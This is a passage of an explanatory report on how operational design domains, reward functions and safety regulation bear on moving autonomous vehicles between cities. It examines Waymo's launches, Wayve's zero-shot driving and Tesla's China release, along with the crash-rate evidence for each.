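In Khastgir's specification, a zone can be a geofenced area, a school zone, a region or state, or a place where tall buildings block positioning signals. Direction of travel is a property of the lanes and can be either right-hand or left-hand traffic.

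One of the specification's sample ODDs allows motorways and other large roads but not minor ones. It requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and left-hand traffic. A version written in sentences adds that the vehicle may not use motorways in rain. A simple checklist can't express this condition because it lists each attribute separately.

A manufacturer that lists an attribute in its operational design domain (ODD) without detail has to comply with everything under it, so "roundabouts" covers mini, double and large ones, with or without signals. If the training city had only mini roundabouts, a reward function learned there may have no sensible value for the others, even though the ODD includes them.

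Under ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft international standard, the manufacturer sets the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might allow two minutes of heavy rain, for example. The vehicle has to compare its surroundings with the ODD as it drives. If it is about to leave the ODD, it should switch to a more limited mode, ask a person to take over or stop safely.

### Where the reward fits in

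The ISO standard separates the ODD, which specifies the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where the vehicle will work. A company planning to move to a new city would compare its vehicle's ODD with that city's target domain. ISO warns that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

The standard also separates the ODD, which specifies the operating conditions, from test scenarios, which describe how other road users behave and may define how the vehicle should respond. A driving reward scores such responses, so most of what it measures is outside the ODD by design.

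Routing is even further outside an ODD's scope. Khastgir's specification defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and explicitly excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. An ODD limits which roads a route planner can use but doesn't specify how to choose among them.

The limits set by an operational design domain (ODD) can make a poor reward function more harmful. If an ODD excludes motorways, the planner has to route long trips on smaller roads. But if drivers in the source city used motorways for nearly all their long trips, the data contain few examples of such routes. The planner would then depend on trade-offs learned from those few examples.

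### Pittsburgh and Singapore compared

Suppose a company has a robotaxi in Pittsburgh and wants to operate in Singapore. These are short, hypothetical ODDs for the two cities, with rain limits taken from the moderate and heavy rain bands in Khastgir's specification.

| ODD entry | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | City limits, Pennsylvania law | Main island, Singapore law |
| Roads | Motorways, main and minor roads | Motorways, main and minor roads |
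| Vehicle speed | Up to 90 km/h | Up to 90 km/h |
| Direction of travel | Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic |
| Junctions | All types | All types |
| Special structures | Bridges and tunnels | Bridges and tunnels |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm an hour | Up to 50 mm an hour |
| Road users | Cars, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians | Cars, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians |

Five of the eight entries, including the speed limit, are identical apart from the place they describe. A reward function learned in Pittsburgh could still fail in another city in ways related to almost any of them.

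| ODD entry | How the Pittsburgh reward could fail | Does comparing the ODDs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | It favours right turns because drivers may turn right on red | Partly |
| Roads and speed | It confuses a liking for main roads with a liking for speed | No |
| Direction of travel | It penalizes left turns, which no longer cross oncoming traffic | Yes |
| Junctions | Its penalty per segment adds up faster on shorter segments | No |
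| Special structures | It has no useful weight for road charges | No |
| Rain | It values following distances that are too short for heavy rain | Yes |
| Road users | Its standards for giving way suit Pittsburgh | No |

Comparing the two cities' operational design domains clearly works for direction of travel and rain. Each has its own entry, and the entries differ between the cities, so an engineer who compares them will know to check any part of the reward that involves turns or stopping distances.

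The zone entry is less specific. Pennsylvania allows a right turn on red without a sign permitting it, but Singapore allows the equivalent left turn only where there is such a sign. If an ODD names the two jurisdictions, the engineer knows to check a different set of traffic rules, but not which rule has affected the reward.

The two cities' junction entries match, but Singapore's street segments are shorter. The Pittsburgh taxi model's penalty per segment would therefore add up to about 22 seconds per kilometre in Singapore, compared with 15 in Pittsburgh. Neither taxonomy has an entry for how often a map divides a road into segments.

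An ODD can leave out road charges. Khastgir's specification lists toll plazas because a vehicle has to drive through them, but Singapore charges for some busy roads electronically, without plazas. Pittsburgh has no toll roads within the city, so a reward function learned there might not penalize routes that incur Singapore's charges.

### Combinations that the entries miss

Two simpler, imaginary cities make the problem with roads and speeds easier to see. In the source city, traffic moves at 60 km/h on every main road and 30 km/h on every minor road, so a kilometre takes one minute on a main road and two on a minor road. One reward function gives a penalty of 1 per minute. Another ignores time and gives a penalty of 1 per kilometre on main roads and 2 per kilometre on minor roads. Each route in the source city therefore has the same penalty under both functions, as in the earlier example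 of a regular grid.

In the target city, traffic moves at 20 km/h on a main road and at 40 km/h on a minor road of the same length beside it.

| Reward | Main road, per km | Minor road, per km | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per minute | 3.0 | 1.5 | Minor road |
| Cost by road type | 1.0 | 2.0 | Main road |

An operational design domain (ODD) that allows both types of road at any speed up to 60 km/h includes both cities, even though the target city has a combination of road type and speed that the source city never had.

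Manufacturers can record some combinations of ODD attributes. In the ISO draft's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists a proposal to make the UN's safety rules refer to dependencies between the values of ODD attributes, as well as between the attributes themselves. A company could therefore limit its vehicle to main roads with fast traffic and minor roads with slow traffic. This would exclude the ambiguous case but also bar the vehicle from main roads at rush hour.

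Even that ODD would miss ambiguities between whole routes. In the earlier example of routes X and Y, every street and junction could be inside the ODD. The error appears only when a planner compares a long route with few junctions to a short one with many. A vehicle checks its ODD against the conditions around it, so the check cannot detect that another route would have been better.

Both taxonomies let manufacturers add entries, so a company could record more of what its reward depends on. The ISO draft calls for an objective way to measure each attribute. A routing team could add the range of junctions per kilometre on its training routes. In the regular grid, this value was always 10. Route Y also has 10 junctions per kilometre, but route X has 2.5, so the team could use the new entry to identify X as a route whose ranking the data do not support.

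A driving team could similarly set a minimum rate at which drivers give way. If 80% of drivers in the source city stop for pedestrians at marked crossings, the ODD could require at least 70% in any new city. Someone would have to measure the rate locally before launch, which is more work than reading a map. The rate would not explain why drivers stop, but it would show a difference between cities that the description "cars and pedestrians" leaves out.

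### Whether safety cases and local tests fill the gaps

An operational design domain (ODD) limits a vehicle's use, and other parts of the safety process deal with how the vehicle behaves within those limits. ISO treats defining the ODD as one step in developing a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Companies then test the vehicle in many scenarios, including ones where other road users behave badly.

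New international rules take the same approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of one draft, reports that manufacturers must describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic of the operational design domain. They must also monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites a co-chair who explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests.

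Tests on local roads have a fair chance of exposing dangerous driving, such as when an imported reward makes a vehicle pull out in front of Singapore's motorcyclists. Engineers can also test the reward more directly by using it to score recordings of careful local drivers. Canevaro and colleagues did this and found that the nuPlan scoring rule was too strict for their new cities.

The ISO standard requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the operational design domain (ODD) to measure how much of the ODD the tests cover. Depending on where the scenarios come from, this measure may not reflect differences between cities. If the ODD has no entry for local habits of giving way, a company can report full coverage using simulated drivers who all behave as people do in Pittsburgh.

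A safety case usually won't reveal that a routing reward works badly in a new city. A route that takes six minutes longer than the one local people would choose can be perfectly safe and legal, so the operator has little reason to mention it in the safety case. The operator would have to find the problem through passengers' complaints or by comparing its routes with local trips. It is probably right to leave this to the operator, since regulators have no obvious duty to prevent safe but slow routes. However, this means that permission to drive in a city is not evidence that a routing reward works there.

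### The state of the law in late 2026

Two UN agreements cover vehicle rules, and each now has a regulation on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the new framework in June 2026.

The first, a global technical regulation, does not become national law by itself. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't adopt it gives written notice of the reason. China's representative said the country's national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

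The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize one another's approvals. It is still a draft in early December 2026. Countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 already requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended these rules in March and is in force. The EU's research centre, JRC (2025), has added guidance on ODDs and on the tests that approval authorities carry out.

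Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances where it is intended to be used. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government brought pilot passenger services forward to spring 2026 and said it would implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

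### Entering a new area

None of these rules requires an operator to show that it learned its reward function locally. They regulate how the vehicle drives and let the manufacturer choose the method, which is sensible because where a reward function was learned does not determine whether it is good.

Under the UN rules, the description of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) includes geographic limits. A company that wants to go beyond those limits has to revise the description and any part of the safety case that depends on it. If the ODD instead describes a kind of road found in both the current city and the new one, the company may have much less to change. A company can therefore move a vehicle into a city with unfamiliar driving habits more easily under a broadly written ODD than under a narrow geofence.

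The EU regulation lets member states regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so an operator with an approved vehicle may still need national or local permission to carry passengers in another city.

In Britain, under the 2024 Act, the operator of a taxi-like service needs a permit and the consent of the taxi licensing authority for each area it will serve. An authority that knows its streets could ask about local driving habits that the ODD leaves out, such as how drivers treat cyclists on a particular roundabout.

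California makes the ODD part of the permit. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, a manufacturer has to identify its ODD and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. To add an area, the manufacturer needs the Department of Motor Vehicles to approve an amendment to the permit. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

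## Deployed vehicles and robots in new cities

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened in 15 American cities by mid-September 2026, nine of them since February. No experiment has moved a driving system between cities so often. But the results are hard to interpret because Waymo adapts its system before it starts carrying passengers and reports the adapted version's performance.

### What Waymo does before a launch

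Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company prepares to drive in a new city. Engineers compare how the vehicles drive there with an established baseline and look for unusual local features. If necessary, they refine the AI to handle these features, which the company says are becoming fewer with every city. They then validate the changes on the road and in simulation and include them in regular software releases. This suggests that the cities share one system, so a change made for Miami would also reach Phoenix.

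Waymo began manual driving in London in December 2025, according to Leggett's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (2026). By late January, about 24 cars were mapping the streets and collecting data, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles, and Waymo used the data to train its system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). In April the cars began to drive themselves, with specialists behind the wheel. Training in the simulated London resembles NOMAD's training on Singapore's map, except that Waymo also had recordings from local roads.

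Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several parts of the system that might need changes for a new city. The last column below is an inference from what each part does.

| Part | What it does | What could change in a new city |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed map | Gives the car a memory of the road, as an extra input beside its sensors | Everything, since each city needs its own |
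| Cameras, lidar and radar | Detect objects, signs and signals | Unfamiliar signs, vehicles and road markings |
| Validation layer | Checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law | The traffic law |
| Critic | Flags undesirable driving, on the road and in simulation | Standards of good driving |

The Critic is the closest of these to a reward function. It evaluates whether the car drives safely, obeys traffic law, turns smoothly and brakes comfortably. Waymo uses the driving that the Critic flags to choose data for retraining. Neither post explains whether the Critic applies the same standards in every city, or what engineers refine in the AI when they find a local peculiarity. They could be changing the reward, improving the policy under the same reward, or making the recognition of local signs more reliable.

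### Nine American launches in seven months

In November 2025 Waymo began driving without anyone behind the wheel in Miami and said that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. Its blog posts announcing the first public rides are dated 24 February 2026 for those four cities and 7 April for Nashville. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on 1 September and Las Vegas about two weeks later. In late October Waymo announced almost 250 square miles of new territory in five areas where it already operated.

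In the first four cities, Waymo went from testing empty cars to carrying passengers in about three months. That period covers only the last stage and doesn't show how much retraining came before it. The dates also depend on depots, vehicles and permits. For example, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the final approval for San Diego on 21 August, 11 days before the service opened there. Waymo had evidently prepared most of the launch by then, so San Diego's place in the sequence is weak evidence of how hard its streets were to learn.

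Waymo says that each new city brings fewer surprises. This is plausible, because a tenth city is likely to resemble at least one of the previous nine, but the company doesn't publish a count of the surprises. Even a falling count would be evidence about a system trained on many cities, not about whether a reward function learned in one city works in another.

### London, Tokyo and Munich

Outside the United States, Waymo's preparations have taken longer.

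| City | First local driving | Self-driving with a specialist on board | Driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | April 2025 | Under way by March 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| London | December 2025 | From April 2026 | Planned for 2026, subject to permits |
| Munich | Planned for autumn 2026 | After mapping | Planned for late 2027 |

Waymo's timetable for London included a passenger pilot in April 2026 and a commercial service in September. According to Popa, a driverless service there needs the Vehicle Certification Agency to list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in London, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency to issue a passenger permit, and Transport for London to consent. None of these had happened by late August. Transport for London's director of strategy said in July that she saw no rush to publish its guidelines.

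The missing permits are enough to explain why nobody could sell a driverless ride in London that September. They don't show that the cars were ready, because the first approval depends on how well the vehicle drives. An agency might take months to decide whether or not the car drives well, so outsiders can't tell from a delay whether the car is ready.

The London Assembly's transport committee leaves that question open in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026). It points out that operators' safety claims are based on American cities, and says it is unconvinced that they will hold on London's complex road network. The committee also heard about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres, though its summary does not say which cities they occurred in.

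Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* makes the launch conditional on regulators' approval and on fully validating the technology, so the schedule depends partly on how well the system drives. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu started by manually mapping seven central areas, including Shinjuku and Shibuya, and The Robot Report noted that the system would have to adapt to left-hand traffic. According to Waymo (2026), these drivers have covered wide main roads and narrow local streets to collect the data needed for adapting the system. A company whose software already worked in Tokyo would still want a map and a safety check, but it would have less reason to collect driving data for a year.

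Waymo plans the same sequence for Munich. Reuters' *Waymo to begin testing autonomous vehicles in Munich* (2026) reported in August that people would first drive the cars to map the roads, and that specialists would then supervise the cars. Waymo said this period would help the system adapt to local driving. The company has about 15 months before the planned launch to map the city, do any retraining, validate the system and obtain German permits, and it has not said how it will divide that time.

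### Crash rates by city

Waymo publishes crash rates for the five American areas where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison for four of them in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles, with data to March 2026, and the IIHS result for all crashes that people would typically report to the police, with data from 2021 to 2024.

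| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo, injury crashes | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS, reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% | −71% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% | — |

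Across the five areas, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark. In a September update covering 270 million miles through the end of June, the reductions were 82% and 95%.

The human benchmark starts from police reports and total miles driven in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 reported crashes count as 100.

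The last step adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their citywide rate is 3. If a robotaxi does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the benchmark becomes 5, the rate for people driving the same mix of areas. A robotaxi with a rate of 1 is then 80% below the benchmark instead of 67%.

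The benchmark does not account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Reporting habits may also vary between cities, so a single national correction of 32% could make the benchmark too high in some cities and too low in others.

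These percentages are a poor way to rank cities by how well the system transferred. Human rates range from 2.03 to 7.25 across cities, a factor of 3.6, while Waymo's range from 0.57 to 0.93, a factor of 1.6. Los Angeles has the smallest improvement mainly because its human benchmark is low. Measured against San Francisco's benchmark, Waymo's Los Angeles rate would be an 87% improvement.

The rates for the newer areas are also uncertain. Atlanta's rate of 0.93 crashes per million miles is based on five crashes in 5.4 million miles, which gives a standard 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.2. The whole interval is well below the human rate of 6.60, so the cars have clearly done well there. But it also includes Phoenix's rate of 0.57, so nobody can yet say whether Waymo drives better or worse in Atlanta than in Phoenix.

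The IIHS researchers had even less data. They found 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles across all four cities, and they warn that the sample was small in Austin, where Waymo only began limited operation in 2024. The later figure of −79% could mean that Waymo's system improved in Austin, but the IIHS figure could equally have been due to bad luck.

The difference between the two studies is harder to explain in San Francisco, where both had plenty of miles but one found an improvement of 90% and the other 35%. The first counts injuries, while the second also counts crashes that only damage property, which driverless cars seem to avoid less well. Waymo's adjustment for location probably widens the difference.

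These figures cover only the system that Waymo had already adapted, so they don't measure a transfer gap. Human drivers are a useful standard for public safety, but a system could lose half its ability in a new city and still crash less often than they do.

### What a low crash rate says about the reward

Low crash rates in five areas are good evidence that the whole system, including its reward function, is safe enough there. They are much weaker evidence that the parts of the reward function that depend on local habits are right, because a car with the wrong standards for when to wait or give way would annoy people and hold up traffic long before it injured anyone.

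One pattern in Waymo's crash data may reflect this. Its cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 47% of Waymo's injury crashes, against 16% for the benchmark. A car that brakes where local drivers expect it to go would be hit from behind more often, but so would any careful car among inattentive drivers, since it can do little about the driver behind it. The published totals combine the five areas and do not separate these explanations.

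Better evidence would be records of complaints, blocked junctions, journey times and remote assistance for each city, broken down by weeks since launch. The hesitancy reported to the London Assembly is the right kind of observation, but it was reported without a location or rate, so it can't show whether the cause was a yielding standard carried over from another city, an uncertain perception system or a map error.

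### Wayve's zero-shot cities

Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, tries to avoid most of this local preparation. Its system uses no high-definition map, so errors in a local map can't cause it to fail. According to a 2026 funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's site, Wayve drove "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan within a year. The company trained the underlying model on data from over 70 countries.

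Wayve defines zero-shot as having no fine-tuning for a particular city before driving there. This is weaker than having no data from the city, because the general training set may include recordings from its streets. Wayve's slides about its AI-500 roadshow, a tour of test cities, appear to show that it had no prior data from 14% of the cities and sparse data from partners for 47%, which would leave 39% with more than sparse data. Varese in Italy and Minato in Tokyo were among the cities with no prior data.

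The metric in the funding announcement is the number of cities. A city counts the same whether the person in the car had to intervene once or fifty times, so the figure shows how widely the system can operate but not how well. The slides describe the driving as hands-off, which is a form of driver assistance, and the supervisor's interventions can hide many small failures.

Wayve's figures for the United States are closer to a measurement. The company first tested its British-trained system there with no local training, then added 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that performance then approached the British level, while EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* describes it as parity. Both comparisons rely on Wayve's own measure of how well the system drives in Britain. At an average of 40 km/h, 500 hours is about 20,000 km, or 12,400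 miles. That is less than Waymo drove by hand in London, but too much to say that Wayve needs no local data when it enters a country.

Wayve's system had to adapt to America for several reasons. Recognizing new road signs is a matter of perception. Turning right on red is a local rule, and a British reward might well penalize it as running a red light. Merging onto freeways and turning left across traffic depend on which side of the road people drive on, and also on how readily other drivers make room. Because Wayve trained on all of this together, we can't tell how much of the 500 hours went to each.

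Wayve also found that training on data from Britain, the United States and Germany gave better results in each country than training on local data alone. This fits the theory that varied environments resolve ambiguities that a single environment leaves open. But the combined training set was presumably also larger, and the announcement doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

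In September 2026 Wayve and Uber opened London's first robotaxi service, with a driver ready to take over, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver, and that no one had used the driverless route opened in May. The driver's presence is therefore no evidence that the system needs one. The cars still had licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A pilot with Uber in Tokyo will also start with safety operators on board, Just Auto reports. London is Wayve's home city, so the Tokyo pilot will be better evidence on transfer.

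### Tesla in China

Tesla released city driving assistance in China in February 2025 with less local preparation. On an earnings call the month before, Elon Musk said that China did not allow Tesla to send training video abroad and that the US government did not allow it to train in China. Tesla had therefore used internet videos of Chinese streets and simulation. Soon after the release, drivers posted recordings of cars driving in bus and cycle lanes, and some reported traffic fines.

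Musk had named bus lanes as particularly difficult because many are closed to cars only at certain hours. A planner that rewards progress will tend to favour an empty lane, but entering a bus lane may be legal at noon and an offence at six. The error could come from failing to read the sign, not knowing the rule, or using a policy that learned in America to treat any open lane as usable. A reward that penalizes driving in illegal lanes would be right in both countries, but it can only work if the car has a way to identify those lanes. These incidents are anecdotes without a rate per mile, so they can show how a transfer fails but not how often.

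### Which cities appear in the evidence

Companies choose where to operate, and Waymo points out that the five areas for which it has published crash rates have no significant snow. Neither its figures nor the human benchmarks therefore include driving in snow. Waymo's Denver service opened too recently to be in the data, and a winter there will be a harder test than expanding to another Sun Belt city. Waymo plans to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028.

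Companies also choose when to open to the public in each city. Suppose a system without local training needs help every 2,000 miles in one city and every 200 in another. The company works on both until the system needs help only every 20,000 miles, then opens. A comparison of the two services will show no difference, even though the system first needed help ten times as often in the second city and may have taken far more relearning there. If the system never reaches that standard in a third city, the company won't open there, and the comparison will leave that city out.

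The third filter is publication. Waymo added Atlanta to its city figures after about five million miles, when the system had already gone through preparation, launch and many software updates. The first weeks in a city, when an imported reward or policy would do the most harm, contribute very little to these averages.

A small difference between Phoenix and Atlanta could therefore mean either that the system transferred almost perfectly or that engineers repaired it thoroughly before launch. To show which explanation is right, the companies would need to publish, from their own records, the score on the first day of supervised driving, before any local changes, for every city they tried. They would also need to state whether later changes affected the reward, the policy, perception or the map.
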